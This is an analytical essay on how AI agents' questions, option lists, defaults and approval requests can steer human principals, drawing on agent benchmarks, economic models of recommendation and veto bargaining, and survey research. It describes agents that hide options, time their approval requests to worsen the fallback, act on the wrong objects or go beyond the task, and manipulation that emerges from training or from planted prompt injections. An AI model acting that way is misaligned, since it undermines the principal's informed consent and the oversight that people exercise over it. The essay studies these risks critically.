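# How an AI system's questions and escalations can steer the people who answer them

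## How AI systems put questions to people, and where steering can enter

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and change settings as well as write text. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and their instructions leave things out. When an agent finds a gap, it can guess, or it can ask a person and act on the reply. Asking returns the decision to a person, which seems safe, but the agent usually chooses whether and when to ask, which options to show and which to recommend. Each of those choices can change the reply.

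Steering means changing which answer a person gives by choosing what to ask, show or suggest, whether or not anyone intends it. Manipulation is steering that serves an aim other than the person's own, works covertly or bypasses the person's judgement, though its exact criteria are disputed. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whose answer counts as authority.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide an agent system into the model, the harness, the environment it acts on and the principal, who is the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and user interface. A question to a person passes through both the model and the harness. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the principal from staff who grant approvals on the principal's behalf, and from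 people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

### Why instructions leave things open

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to cut the organisation's cloud storage bill, but doesn't say how much to save or which data the agent may delete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts such gaps into goals (what the finished result should be), context (which files, sources or systems are relevant) and constraints (what the agent must leave alone). Each can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or missing. The goal here is ambiguous, because "cut" could mean by 5% or by half. If auditors require the organisation to keep certain backups for seven years and nobody tells the agent, a constraint is missing.

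The effect of an incomplete instruction depends heavily on what is missing. Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks, wrote six incomplete versions of each, and ran five models in four harnesses. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full instructions. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents were sometimes breaking rules that nobody had shown them, so the drop in compliance does not measure bad judgement. It does mean that a job can look finished while a gap in the instruction has gone unnoticed.

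Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested 69 kinds of operations task, including several close to the storage example, such as deleting expired objects, shortening log retention and adding a rule that removes data after a set time. Depending on the model and harness, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted affected a wrong object or went further than the task required. The main cause was a vague target. The share of acting runs that did only what the task required fell from 67.9% when the instruction named its target exactly to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. These results are for agents working without a human check, since Ji and colleagues had switched off confirmation of individual actions, and several of the models were small.

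### What an agent can do about a gap

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts agents facing an ambiguity into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of having seen it. The last two groups are guessing, and both forms of guessing produce a silent case, a decision the system made without asking anyone, though a stated assumption at least gives the reader something to correct.

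Instead of making a decision automatically, an AI agent can escalate it, which means handing it to a person. The agent can ask a clarifying question to settle something the instruction left open. It can ask a person to allow or refuse one specific action, such as deleting a named folder. Or it can refer the whole matter to someone better placed to decide, such as the organisation's records officer.

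Approval requests and clarifying questions have different triggers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an approval policy, a set of rules for when the agent must ask before acting. Such a rule can force an approval request even if the model detects no problem. A clarifying question normally depends on the model detecting that information is missing and judging that it matters.

### One exchange from start to finish

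In the storage example, the agent inspects the account and finds three workable ways to save money. Deleting backups older than a year would save $3,000 a month. Moving the archives of finished projects to slower, cheaper storage would save $2,400 without deleting anything. Keeping logs for 90 days instead of 365 would save $1,200. From here on, the agent can use its own judgment at six points.

1. It decides what counts as a gap. It may register that the manager never mentioned deletion, or it may read "cut the bill" as permission.

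2. It decides whether to ask. Say it puts the chance that the manager would accept deletion at 80%. The escalation threshold is the estimated chance of being right below which a system hands the decision over. With a threshold of 90% the agent asks; with 75% it deletes. Developers may fix the threshold, but the estimate comes from the model, and it is only as good as the model's calibration: of all the judgements it rates at 80%, about 80% should turn out right.

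3. It picks the moment. Before any deletion, every measure is still available. Halfway through, the question has become whether to finish the job.

4. It picks the subject. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often when the possible damage was greater. They suggest that a missing target gives the agent a concrete set of candidates to ask about, while danger alone points to no missing fact. An agent with this habit would ask the manager which backup folder to clear, and never whether deletion is acceptable.

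5. It writes the option set, meaning the alternatives it shows as opposed to all those that exist. Here it shows deletion, shorter log retention and no change. It leaves out the archive move. It also makes deletion the default, the option that takes effect or carries the recommendation unless the person chooses otherwise.

6. It interprets the answer. The manager picks deletion, and the agent decides whether that covers one clean-up or a monthly rule, and one account or all of them.

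The agent then records that the manager chose to delete the backups, and proceeds as if the manager wanted this. The record is accurate, but the manager chose from a list that left out the archive move, and might well have preferred to give up $600 a month in savings and keep the backups.

### Who writes the options and who displays them

Current question tools put most of this discretion in the model. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, documentation for developers who build applications on its model Claude, describes a tool called AskUserQuestion. In its format, the storage question would look like this:

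```json
{
  "question": "How should I cut the storage bill?",
  "header": "Savings",
  "options": [
    { "label": "Delete old backups (Recommended)",
      "description": "Removes backups over a year old; saves $3,000 a month" },
    { "label": "Shorten log retention",
      "description": "Keeps logs for 90 days; saves $1,200 a month" },
    { "label": "No change",
      "description": "Leaves storage as it is" }
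  ],
  "multiSelect": false
}
```

Claude writes all of this text. The developer's application displays it and returns the selection, and Anthropic tells developers they cannot add their own questions to this flow. Each call can contain one to four questions, with two to four options each, so an agent that has found five workable measures must drop one, merge two, or spread them over several questions.

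Users can go beyond the listed options by typing their own answer, if the application allows it. Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text, because the model's options will not always cover what users want, but developers can leave it out. In LangChain's *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION*, which defines a similar tool in a software library for building agents, multiple-choice questions always include an "Other" option. With either tool, the manager still has to think of the archive move unaided.

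Claude receives the reply as the question's text paired with the label of the selected option. A manager who picked deletion only because it was the least bad option sends back the same label as one who wanted it.

There is some evidence that the options agents write can lean toward stopping. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined sessions in which people worked with coding agents to speed up low-level software. The agents asked the humans 35 structured questions, and 24 of these included an option to stop or to accept the current state. Yet every large improvement followed a question from the human that moved the agent to another part of the problem or rejected a limit it had claimed. Offering to stop may simply be polite, and the count does not establish that the offers changed anyone's answer. But a person who had accepted them early would have missed the later gains.

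In a small study of people looking up health information, *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) found that 8 of 15 participants drifted because they relied on the assistant's suggested follow-up prompts instead of phrasing their own questions. The eight included both a regular user and a complete newcomer.

### Where steering can come from

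One possible source of steering is aims the model picked up in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen without any designer wanting it. Models imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and training on human approval can reward whatever wins approval. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks could come to favour questions whose likely answers let it finish.

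Steering can also come from the company that operates the agent. If the storage provider supplied the agent, it might prefer that the options offered to the customer never include moving data to a competitor. It could arrange this with one line of instructions to the model, without telling the customer anything false.

The third is an outsider, who could plant instructions in a stored file telling the agent to recommend deleting a certain folder, or to clear it without asking. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the three as separate problems that need different safeguards, and adds a fourth, people who use their own agents against others. The manager cannot tell from the screen which of them is responsible, because any of them could have produced the same three options.

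### When steering becomes manipulation

The distinction matters because the agent treats the answer as authority to act. Many ethicists hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, but they agree far less on which kinds of influence are manipulative. Carroll and colleagues find four criteria in proposed definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

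A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this appears as a path from the agent's action to its reward that runs through the person's behaviour. For the storage agent, the path might run from the wording of the question to the manager's choice, and then to a task that counts as complete. The path alone proves little about whether a system manipulates people, since a system may never exploit the incentive, and a system without one could manipulate by accident. Finding the path is mainly useful for prevention, because developers can change the incentive.

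Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. One approach they discuss is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. For the storage agent, a tester could make archiving the quickest job and deletion the slowest, with the savings unchanged. If the agent switches its recommendation to archiving, it is probably serving its own convenience, unless the manager also cares about speed. Researchers have no agreed measure of intent, but without the criterion, one-off accidents would count as manipulation.

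Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition for manipulation, because influence that a person notices is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) places covertness in the gap between a stated purpose, such as helping, and a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade. It is hard to say what the person has to be unaware of. The finance manager, for example, knows that an AI wrote the options, but not that it left one out.

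Whether the question harmed the organisation depends on what deletion is compared with. Suppose the manager, on reflection, would value the old backups at $1,000 a month. Deleting them then leaves the organisation $2,000 a month better off than doing nothing, but $400 a month worse off than moving them to the archive. Carroll and colleagues see no way to choose between these baselines without a value judgement.

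Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, avoid part of this problem by separating process harm from outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm because it subverts a person's reasoning, but it may or may not lead to a harmful outcome. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting loaded phrases in an agent's questions would therefore be a poor guide to the questions' effect.

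One could object that an agent can't ask anything without influencing people, because every question has some wording and every list has some order. I think this is right about influence, but Carroll and colleagues reject definitions that count all intentional influence as manipulation. They give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a system is meant to influence students, and a student can consent to that.

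The objection still allows for differences between one unavoidable choice of wording and another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that prompts someone to stand up, in identical words, either because their vital signs suggest a health risk or because an insurer wants compliance with its rules. Dowding and Oprea, writing about politics and public policy, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Applying such a test to the storage question would mean considering whether the manager would still pick deletion after learning why the agent built the list as it did. Learning that deletion comes first because it saves the most would probably not change the manager's choice, but learning that the archive move is missing because it takes longer to carry out probably would. The test is limited because somebody has to know the real reason,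 and a model's own account of its choices may be wrong.

A question can also pass that test and still strongly influence the answer. Carroll and colleagues cite organ donor forms, where switching from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia. Many people would call that a benign nudge. But an agent that treats each answer as what its principal wants has a problem whenever another reasonable form of the question would have produced a different answer, even if nobody is at fault.

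## How the choice of options and the order of questions decide the outcome

Inertia can explain why so few people leave a donor register, but a questioner can determine the answer even when the person isn't lazy, correctly compares the options shown and sees no recommended choice. Two economic models show how. In one, an assistant narrows a list by asking a series of questions. In the other, a person can only accept or refuse a single proposal. Both models assume that the system asks, though it may have reasons not to.

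### A conversation as a series of splits

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) treats each question from an AI assistant as a way of splitting a list. The assistant divides n items into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value to them. The assistant keeps splitting the chosen group until the user picks a group with only one item, which they receive. For example, "Casual or fine dining?" splits the list into two large groups. The most important split in the model sets one item against all the others, as in "Do you want this one, or something else?" The paper calls this a recommendation.

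The user initially knows nothing about the items. They learn a group's average value when they see it, but learn an individual item's value only when it is the only one in its group. The assistant has no information about what each item is worth to the user, but it does have information about its own payoff from each item. That payoff could be a commission, or it could reflect a more public-spirited goal such as safety or a balanced range of sources. When two groups tie, the user picks the one that is better for the assistant.

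Take four restaurants, where A is worth 6 to the user, B is worth 10, and C and D are worth 2 each.

| First question | Average value of each group | Where the user ends up |
|---|---|---|
| A, or something else? | 6 against 4.67 | A, worth 6 |
| B, or something else? | 10 against 3.33 | B, worth 10 |
| One of A and B, or one of C and D? | 8 against 2 | B, worth 10 |
| One of A and C, or one of B and D? | 4 against 6 | B, worth 10 |
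| A, B, C or D? | 6, 10, 2 and 2 | B, worth 10 |

An assistant that earns most from A should therefore offer A first. If it offers C first and the user declines, A only ties with the average of B and D. If it then offers D and the user declines again, only B is left to compare with A, and the user prefers B.

Nothing in the first row is false. The user compared 6 with 4.67 and took the larger, so they have no reason to complain, but having taken A, they never find out about B. Banchio and colleagues prove that, in general, users never wish they had picked a different group, given the averages they have seen.

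### The limit on steering

The assistant can't steer the user to an item worth less than the average of the original list. Each time the assistant splits a list into groups, the user picks the group with the highest average value. That average is at least as high as the whole list's, because the list's average is the average of the groups' averages, weighted by group size. The average value of the remaining items therefore never falls during the conversation. The four restaurants average 5, so no sequence of questions leads to C or D.

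An assistant can, however, get any item at or above the list's average accepted by offering it first, on its own. Suppose an item is worth v and the other n − 1 items average r. The average of the whole list is then (v + (n − 1)r)/n, and v is at least this large exactly when v is at least r.

This protection is weaker than it may sound. If the best item is worth b and the user ends up with another worth v, the list's average is at least (v + b)/n, because the other items are worth zero or more. Since v can't be below the average, v is at least b/(n − 1). A user can therefore end up with as little as a third of the best available value with four options, and a tenth with eleven. Poor options weaken the protection further by lowering the average. If the list held only A and B, it would average 8 and the user could not end up with A. Adding C and D, which this user would never choose, lowers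 the average enough to make A a possible outcome. The list is fixed in the model, but an agent that writes its own options can add poor ones.

The storage example works the same way. If the agent asks, "Should I delete the old backups, or do something else?", the manager compares deletion, worth $2,000 a month once the lost backups are counted, with an average of $1,800 for the archive move and shorter log retention. The manager chooses deletion and misses the archive move, worth $2,400, even though the agent has ruled nothing out.

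### Why the assistant might randomise

An assistant that knew the user's values would first offer the reachable item that best served its own objective. Without that knowledge, it has to guess which item to offer first, and a wrong guess can put the item it was aiming for out of reach.

Suppose an assistant earns 10 if the user chooses X, 5 for Y and 1 for Z, and the user accepts the first option offered if they value it at least as much as the average of the other two. Offering X first can backfire, even though X earns the assistant the most. If the user values X at 0, Y at 1 and Z at 2, they decline X and then choose Z over Y, so the assistant earns 1. Had it offered Y first, the user would have accepted and the assistant would have earned 5. But offering Y first can lose more. If the user values X at 1, Y at 0 and Z at 2, they decline Y and then choose Z over X, so the assistant earns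 1 instead of the 10 it would have earned by offering X first.

Banchio and colleagues score a policy by its worst case. For each possible set of user values, they divide the assistant's payoff by the payoff it would have received if it had known those values, and the smallest ratio is the policy's score. The best fixed order here scores 1/5. In general, the best fixed order scores the lowest payoff divided by the second highest, so its score approaches zero as the lowest payoff does.

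Random order does better. Write π_i for the assistant's payoff from item i, with π_n the lowest, and p_i for the probability of offering item i first. In the hardest case for item i, the user would accept it as an opening offer but otherwise ends up with item n. The assistant then earns π_i with probability p_i and π_n the rest of the time. Dividing by π_i gives the ratio to maximise, which turns the problem into a linear program:

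```
maximise    g
subject to  p_i + (1 − p_i) × (π_n / π_i) ≥ g    for every item i
            p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n = 1
            every p_i ≥ 0
```

For payoffs of 10, 5 and 1, the constraint for Z holds whatever the assistant does, so it never needs to open with Z. The other two constraints are 0.1 + 0.9p₁ ≥ g and 0.2 + 0.8p₂ ≥ g. The guarantee g is largest when their left-hand sides are equal, and substituting p₂ = 1 − p₁ gives 1.7p₁ = 0.9. So p₁ is 9/17 (about 0.53), p₂ is 8/17 (about 0.47), and g is 49/85 (about 0.58), nearly three times the most a fixed order can guarantee.

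With n items, the guarantee is at least 1/(n − 1). The assistant can get that much by opening with each of the n − 1 better-paying items equally often, which gives it a 1/(n − 1) chance of opening with the right one. It can't guarantee more when those items all pay about the same and the last pays almost nothing. Banchio and colleagues also show that splitting the list into larger groups first never improves the guarantee, so the assistant only needs questions of the form "this, or something else?"

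The guarantee protects the assistant's earnings, and any benefit to the user is incidental. Suppose the assistant earns 10 from restaurant A, 5 from B and 1 from each of the others. The opening probabilities stay the same, so the user gets A 53% of the time and B 47%. An assistant that knew this user's tastes would open with A every time. Memory of past conversations would therefore make steering more effective if the assistant's payoffs differ from the user's.

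Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, compares the fixed policy to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He concludes that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that demands for complete transparency should take this into account. But the fragility is a problem for whoever collects the payoffs, and a user may be quite happy with an assistant that is bad at steering them.

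### How much depends on the assumptions

The model is presented as a theoretical exercise, and its most important assumption is probably that people judge a group by its average. If they judged a group by the best thing in it, a user asked "A, or something else?" would compare 6 with 10 and choose "something else", and every order of questions would end at B. Which rule better describes people must depend on the question. Someone who knows the town's restaurants can think of a favourite when they hear "something else". The finance manager, who doesn't know what else an agent could do about a storage bill, has to rely on a vaguer impression.

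The user in the model is also short-sighted. They take A because it beats the average of the rest, without considering that the assistant might name the rest one at a time. Looking ahead would help the user, though less than being able to return to a declined item. In the model a declined item is gone for good, but in most chats a user can ask for it again. If declining A takes only a few seconds, a patient user can hear every offer and choose B, so the steering then depends on how soon people lose patience.

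The limit on steering also assumes that people judge the averages accurately. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people diagrams with four to eight branches that sorted the reasons why a car might fail to start, such as "battery charge insufficient" and "all other problems". People were quite insensitive to what had been left out. If the same holds for choices, users will undervalue "something else" when nobody spells out what it contains, and the limit would no longer hold. "C, or something else?" should fail to steer users to C, because C is worth 2 and the alternatives average 6, but a user who values the unnamed alternatives at less than a third of their true worth will accept C. Judging why a car won't start is a different task from choosing a restaurant, so this is only suggestive, but the error would favour whichever option the assistant names.

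Earlier questions can also change the answers to later ones. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country when they had just answered a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. The answer options were the same in both cases.

The basic model often overstates the assistant's power because it assumes users have nowhere else to go. When Banchio and colleagues let users leave for an alternative whose value the assistant doesn't know, a user may leave before seeing the one item they would have accepted, which gives the assistant a reason to show several options side by side. For payoffs of 10, 5 and 1, their equations give a guarantee of about 0.40 instead of 0.58, and the assistant has to open with the complete list about 40%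 of the time.

### Leaving an option out

So far every item has been somewhere on the list, even if only under "something else". Banchio and colleagues also consider an assistant that can hide items. If users take what they see at face value and have nowhere else to go, the assistant's best policy is to show only the item that earns it the most. The limit on steering no longer holds, because it applied to the average of the full list. An assistant that earns most from restaurant D can show D alone, and the user ends up with 2.

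They find the opposite when users can observe the average value of the hidden items and leave if that average beats everything on display. Hiding items then gains the assistant nothing, because it could have offered them as one more group, and only users who would otherwise have left would have picked that group. But this result depends on users knowing roughly what they are missing. The finance manager doesn't know that an archive option exists, let alone what it's worth.

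A sceptical person might still draw conclusions from knowing that somebody chose the options. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who privately sees a set of workable policies and puts one forward, and an approver who sometimes can't tell whether it is any good. In the main example, each policy has a random quality x, worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, while refusal is worth 0 to both. On average x is 1, and about 86% of policies benefit both sides. An approver who can't evaluate proposals should therefore accept one drawn at random.

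That changes if the proposer always picks the policy with the largest x out of K. The expected value of x is then 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K. With three policies this is 1.83, and the approver still gains on average. With four it is 2.08, so the approver should refuse without looking, even though an extra option ought to make a good deal easier to find.

If the approver can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time, the proposer has some reason to offer a policy that is good for both sides. With eight policies, Ali and colleagues calculate that the proposer does so 84% of the time. But approvers who can't evaluate the proposal accept only about 17% of the time, and overall 34% of proposals pass. If these approvers accepted more often, the proposer would cherry-pick more often. Drawing a policy at random would be better for both sides, raising the proposer's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.90 and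 the approver's from 0.10 to 1.03.

It's not obvious how well this model describes people answering an AI agent. Its approvers know how many policies there are and what the proposer gains from them, and they reason flawlessly about both, but the people in the fault-tree study barely noticed what was missing. Hidden options can lead a trusting approver to make bad choices and a suspicious one to refuse good proposals. An honest agent would have good proposals refused too, since its principal can't tell it apart from one that cherry-picks.

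### Approve this, or nothing happens

An approval request has an even simpler structure, the same one that *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes in local referendums. An official proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official wants to spend as much as possible and nobody else can make a proposal, so voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best.

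Suppose a company runs 20 servers and the only person who must approve a change is a manager who would ideally run 50. The manager minds having too many as much as having too few, so 80 servers is exactly as bad as 20, and the manager will approve any number in between. An agent that gains from every extra server will propose 80, or 79 if the manager refuses when indifferent. The highest number the manager will accept is twice the ideal number minus the current number, here 100 − 20. At 80, the manager has freely approved a plan that is no better than doing nothing, and the agent has captured the whole benefit of the change.

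The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. With a fallback of 40 servers, the ceiling would be only 60. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. Romer and Rosenthal also saw that the idea could be tested in Oregon, where school districts' fallback budgets were tied to their 1916 spending. Districts that spent little then should have had larger budgets in the 1970s, other things being equal.

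They also conclude that voters can be better off when the official may levy some tax without asking them. In the server example, if the agent has standing permission to run up to 40 servers, a refusal leaves the manager with 40 instead of 20, and the agent can get at most 60 approved, compared with 80 when everything requires approval. Requiring a person's approval for every step can thus increase the agent's bargaining power, provided that only the agent makes proposals and a refusal really does leave things as they were.

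In the referendum model, the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it, but an agent often can because it chooses when to ask. If it has already switched off ten of the 20 servers in preparation for a migration, a refusal leaves the company with ten, and the ceiling rises to 90. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an agent that works until it hits an obstacle and then asks will tend to ask when stopping would cause problems.

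The agent may also influence what the manager thinks the ideal is. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) gives the acceptance rule for someone unsure of their own ideal point. If the harm grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, they accept any proposal up to the same ceiling, calculated from their best estimate of the ideal. Raising the estimate by one unit therefore raises the ceiling by two. A traffic forecast that moves the manager's estimate from 50 servers to 55 raises the largest acceptable proposal from 80 to 90.

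Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows exactly what others will accept. If it doesn't, asking for 80 is risky, because a manager whose ideal is 45 will refuse. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) work out how a proposer should handle this risk. Suppose the agent's own ideal is 80. If low ideal points are more likely than high ones between 20 and 80, its best policy is to let the manager choose any number in that range, so a manager who wants 50 gets 50. If high ideal points are more likely, and the agent's loss is proportional to the distance from 80, it should offer only 80. Kartik and colleagues also find that, when the menu is a range like this one, the proposer offers less choice the more it expects the approver to agree with it. Users therefore have reason to be wary of an agent that knows them well and has stopped offering alternatives.

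### Free text, "none of these" and a second author

Letting people add their own answer to a bad list of options helps less than one would hope. Pew Research Center reports that after the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some heard five issues and could volunteer another, while others answered entirely in their own words. Among those given the list, 58% chose the economy and only 8% named an issue that wasn't on it. Among those who answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named an issue the list didn't include. Most of the people who would have given an unlisted answer evidently chose a listed one when they heard the list. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes a 1979 experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser on what people want from a job, in which open and closed questions also produced very different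 results.

These were opinion surveys, and a manager with money at stake may try harder. Even so, an "Other" box under a list of options is not the same as an open question, and asking the open question first would work better. Pew Research Center puts open questions before related closed ones because people otherwise repeat ideas they have just read. The finance manager couldn't have proposed the archive move, but could have answered "Is there anything you would hate to lose?" If the manager had replied "the backups", an honest agent would have known to look for measures that keep them.

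Open questions take more effort to answer, and people skip them. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, between 3% and just over 50% of its survey panelists leave such questions unanswered, depending on the question. An agent that asked an open question before every small decision would soon get blank replies, so it makes sense to save open questions for choices where a missing option would cause serious problems.

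The value of a "none of these" option depends on what happens when the server manager picks it. If it ends the task, it is the same as refusing, which the manager could always do, and the agent still gets its 80. If it requires the agent to propose something different, the manager can turn down 80 and wait for a better offer, but still needs some idea of what a better offer would look like. "None of these, show me what you left out" would be more useful, although an agent that hid an option once could hide it again.

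Requiring a proposer to offer more options can backfire. In the example from Ali and colleagues, approvers who can never evaluate proposals will accept a single proposal when there are up to three possible policies, and a menu of two when there are up to six. But when approvers can evaluate proposals a quarter of the time and there are eight or more policies, requiring two options lowers the overall acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter. With one option, the proposer has to choose between satisfying the approvers who understand the proposal and exploiting those who don't. With two, it can do both by pairing a good option with a self-serving one, so approvers who can't tell them apart refuse both. As the number of policies grows, the menu in this example has to include about 37% of them before such approvers will accept. Taken literally, a tool that allows four options per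 question could meet that standard with ten workable measures but not with eleven. The exact figure depends on the assumed payoffs, but three or four options out of several dozen seem to be little reason for trust.

The remaining remedy is to have someone else draw up the options. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, recalls that while he was director of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, a medical research society asked him for a survey on using animals from pounds in experiments. He agreed on condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questionnaire. The two sides settled most of the wording between them. They couldn't agree on two questions, so Schuman gave each side's version to a different half of the sample. The wording made little difference to the answers on one question but clearly changed them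 on the other, and the two sides had to decide how to report that change.

An agent's operator could copy much of this. A second system, or a colleague of the manager, could list ways to cut the storage bill without seeing the first agent's list, and the manager would see both lists. The method worked in Michigan because the opponent knew the subject and wanted a different answer. A copy of the same model with the same instructions has neither advantage and would probably leave out the same options. Getting a second list also takes time, which rules it out for most of the small questions an agent asks in a day. The split sample is harder to copy, because a single manager can't answer two versions of a question independently. An operator would have to try the versions on many users and compare the totals.

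## How suggested defaults and wording shift answers

An agent that shows the finance manager every storage measure, including the archive move, can still influence the choice by marking one "(Recommended)", carrying one out unless the manager objects, or describing one more favorably than the others. Psychologists and economists have long run split comparisons like Schuman's to see how much presentation alone affects a choice. They have studied defaults the most.

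### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on three explanations for why people keep defaults. Switching takes effort. People also read the default as advice from whoever set it. Finally, they treat the default as something they already have, so they give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

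This last effect can reverse a choice. As before, suppose the manager values the old backups at $1,000 a month, which makes the archive move worth $2,400 and deletion $2,000. Suppose also that a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. The agent writes, "I've scheduled the old backups for deletion. Should I archive them instead?" Switching to the archive means losing $600 of monthly savings, which feels like losing $1,200, to gain backups worth $1,000, so the manager sticks with deletion. If the agent had scheduled the archive move instead, switching to deletion would have meant gaining $600 and losing backups that felt worth $2,000, so the manager would have kept the archive. With these values, the manager keeps whichever option is the default if losses weigh more than about 1.7 times as much as gains.

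Effort probably matters less for an agent's question than for a donor form. In a tool like AskUserQuestion, the manager has to select something, and the options are all about equally easy to select. Effort matters again when the agent will go ahead unless the manager objects, since only objecting takes effort. A "(Recommended)" label is explicit advice, so its influence should depend on how much the manager trusts the agent. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

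### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. On average, the two groups' means differed by 0.68 within-group standard deviations (d = 0.68). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

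The effect varied widely around the average. The default had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and a significant negative effect in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and when trained raters judged that the default came across as advice or as the status quo. The raters' scores for the effort of switching away from the default made no detectable difference, but few of the studies had made switching noticeably harder.

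Published averages like this one may be too high because journals more readily publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they advise caution because such checks can fail when results vary this much.

The evidence for nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option available, is weaker. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several statistical models of how unpublished results might distort the average, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The average fell to 0.04,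 or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study with several results.

The table converts these figures into percentage points, assuming the two groups end up equally far on either side of 50%. The gap between them is then sin(d/2). Jachimowicz and colleagues use the same kind of conversion for yes-or-no choices. The actual gap is smaller when most people already lean one way.

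| Change in presentation | d | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Default, opt-out against opt-in | 0.68 | 33 points |
| All nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 | 21 points |
| All nudges, corrected | 0.04 | 2 points |
| Nudges to the structure of a choice, uncorrected | 0.58 | 29 points |
| Nudges to the structure of a choice, corrected | 0.12 | 6 points |
| Gain or loss wording in risky choices | 0.31 | 15 points |

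Defaults belong to the "structure" group of nudges, for which the evidence is inconclusive. The corrected estimate of the average effect is 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, so the average effect could be zero or substantial. For nudges that only provide information, Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that the average effect is zero.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised averaging hundreds of very different interventions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the near-zero result depends on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that many negative estimates went unpublished. The data fit another account equally well, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

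Replication Index also calculates that, even in the model Maier and colleagues used, the positive true effects have an average of 0.26. That figure is unimpressive on its own, because the positive half of any bell curve centred near zero has a positive average. But the spread of effects matters for AI agents, because an operator can test many versions of a question and keep the one that works best. Replication Index puts the standard deviation of true effects in that model at about 0.3. If ten wordings of a question varied that much around an average of 0.04, the best would typically have an effect of about 0.5, or a gap of 25 points. Wordings of one question probably vary less in their effects than 447 unrelated interventions do. Still, an operator that keeps whichever version gets the most approvals could end up with a question that strongly steers people, even if the average nudge does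 nothing.

### Losses, numbers and order

Gain and loss wording describes the same outcome from different starting points. The agent can truthfully say that the archive move "saves $2,400 a month" or that it "gives up $600 a month compared with deletion". The d of 0.31 in the table comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, which Jachimowicz and colleagues cite. That analysis covers risky choices, so the effect may differ for the manager's choice between two known savings.

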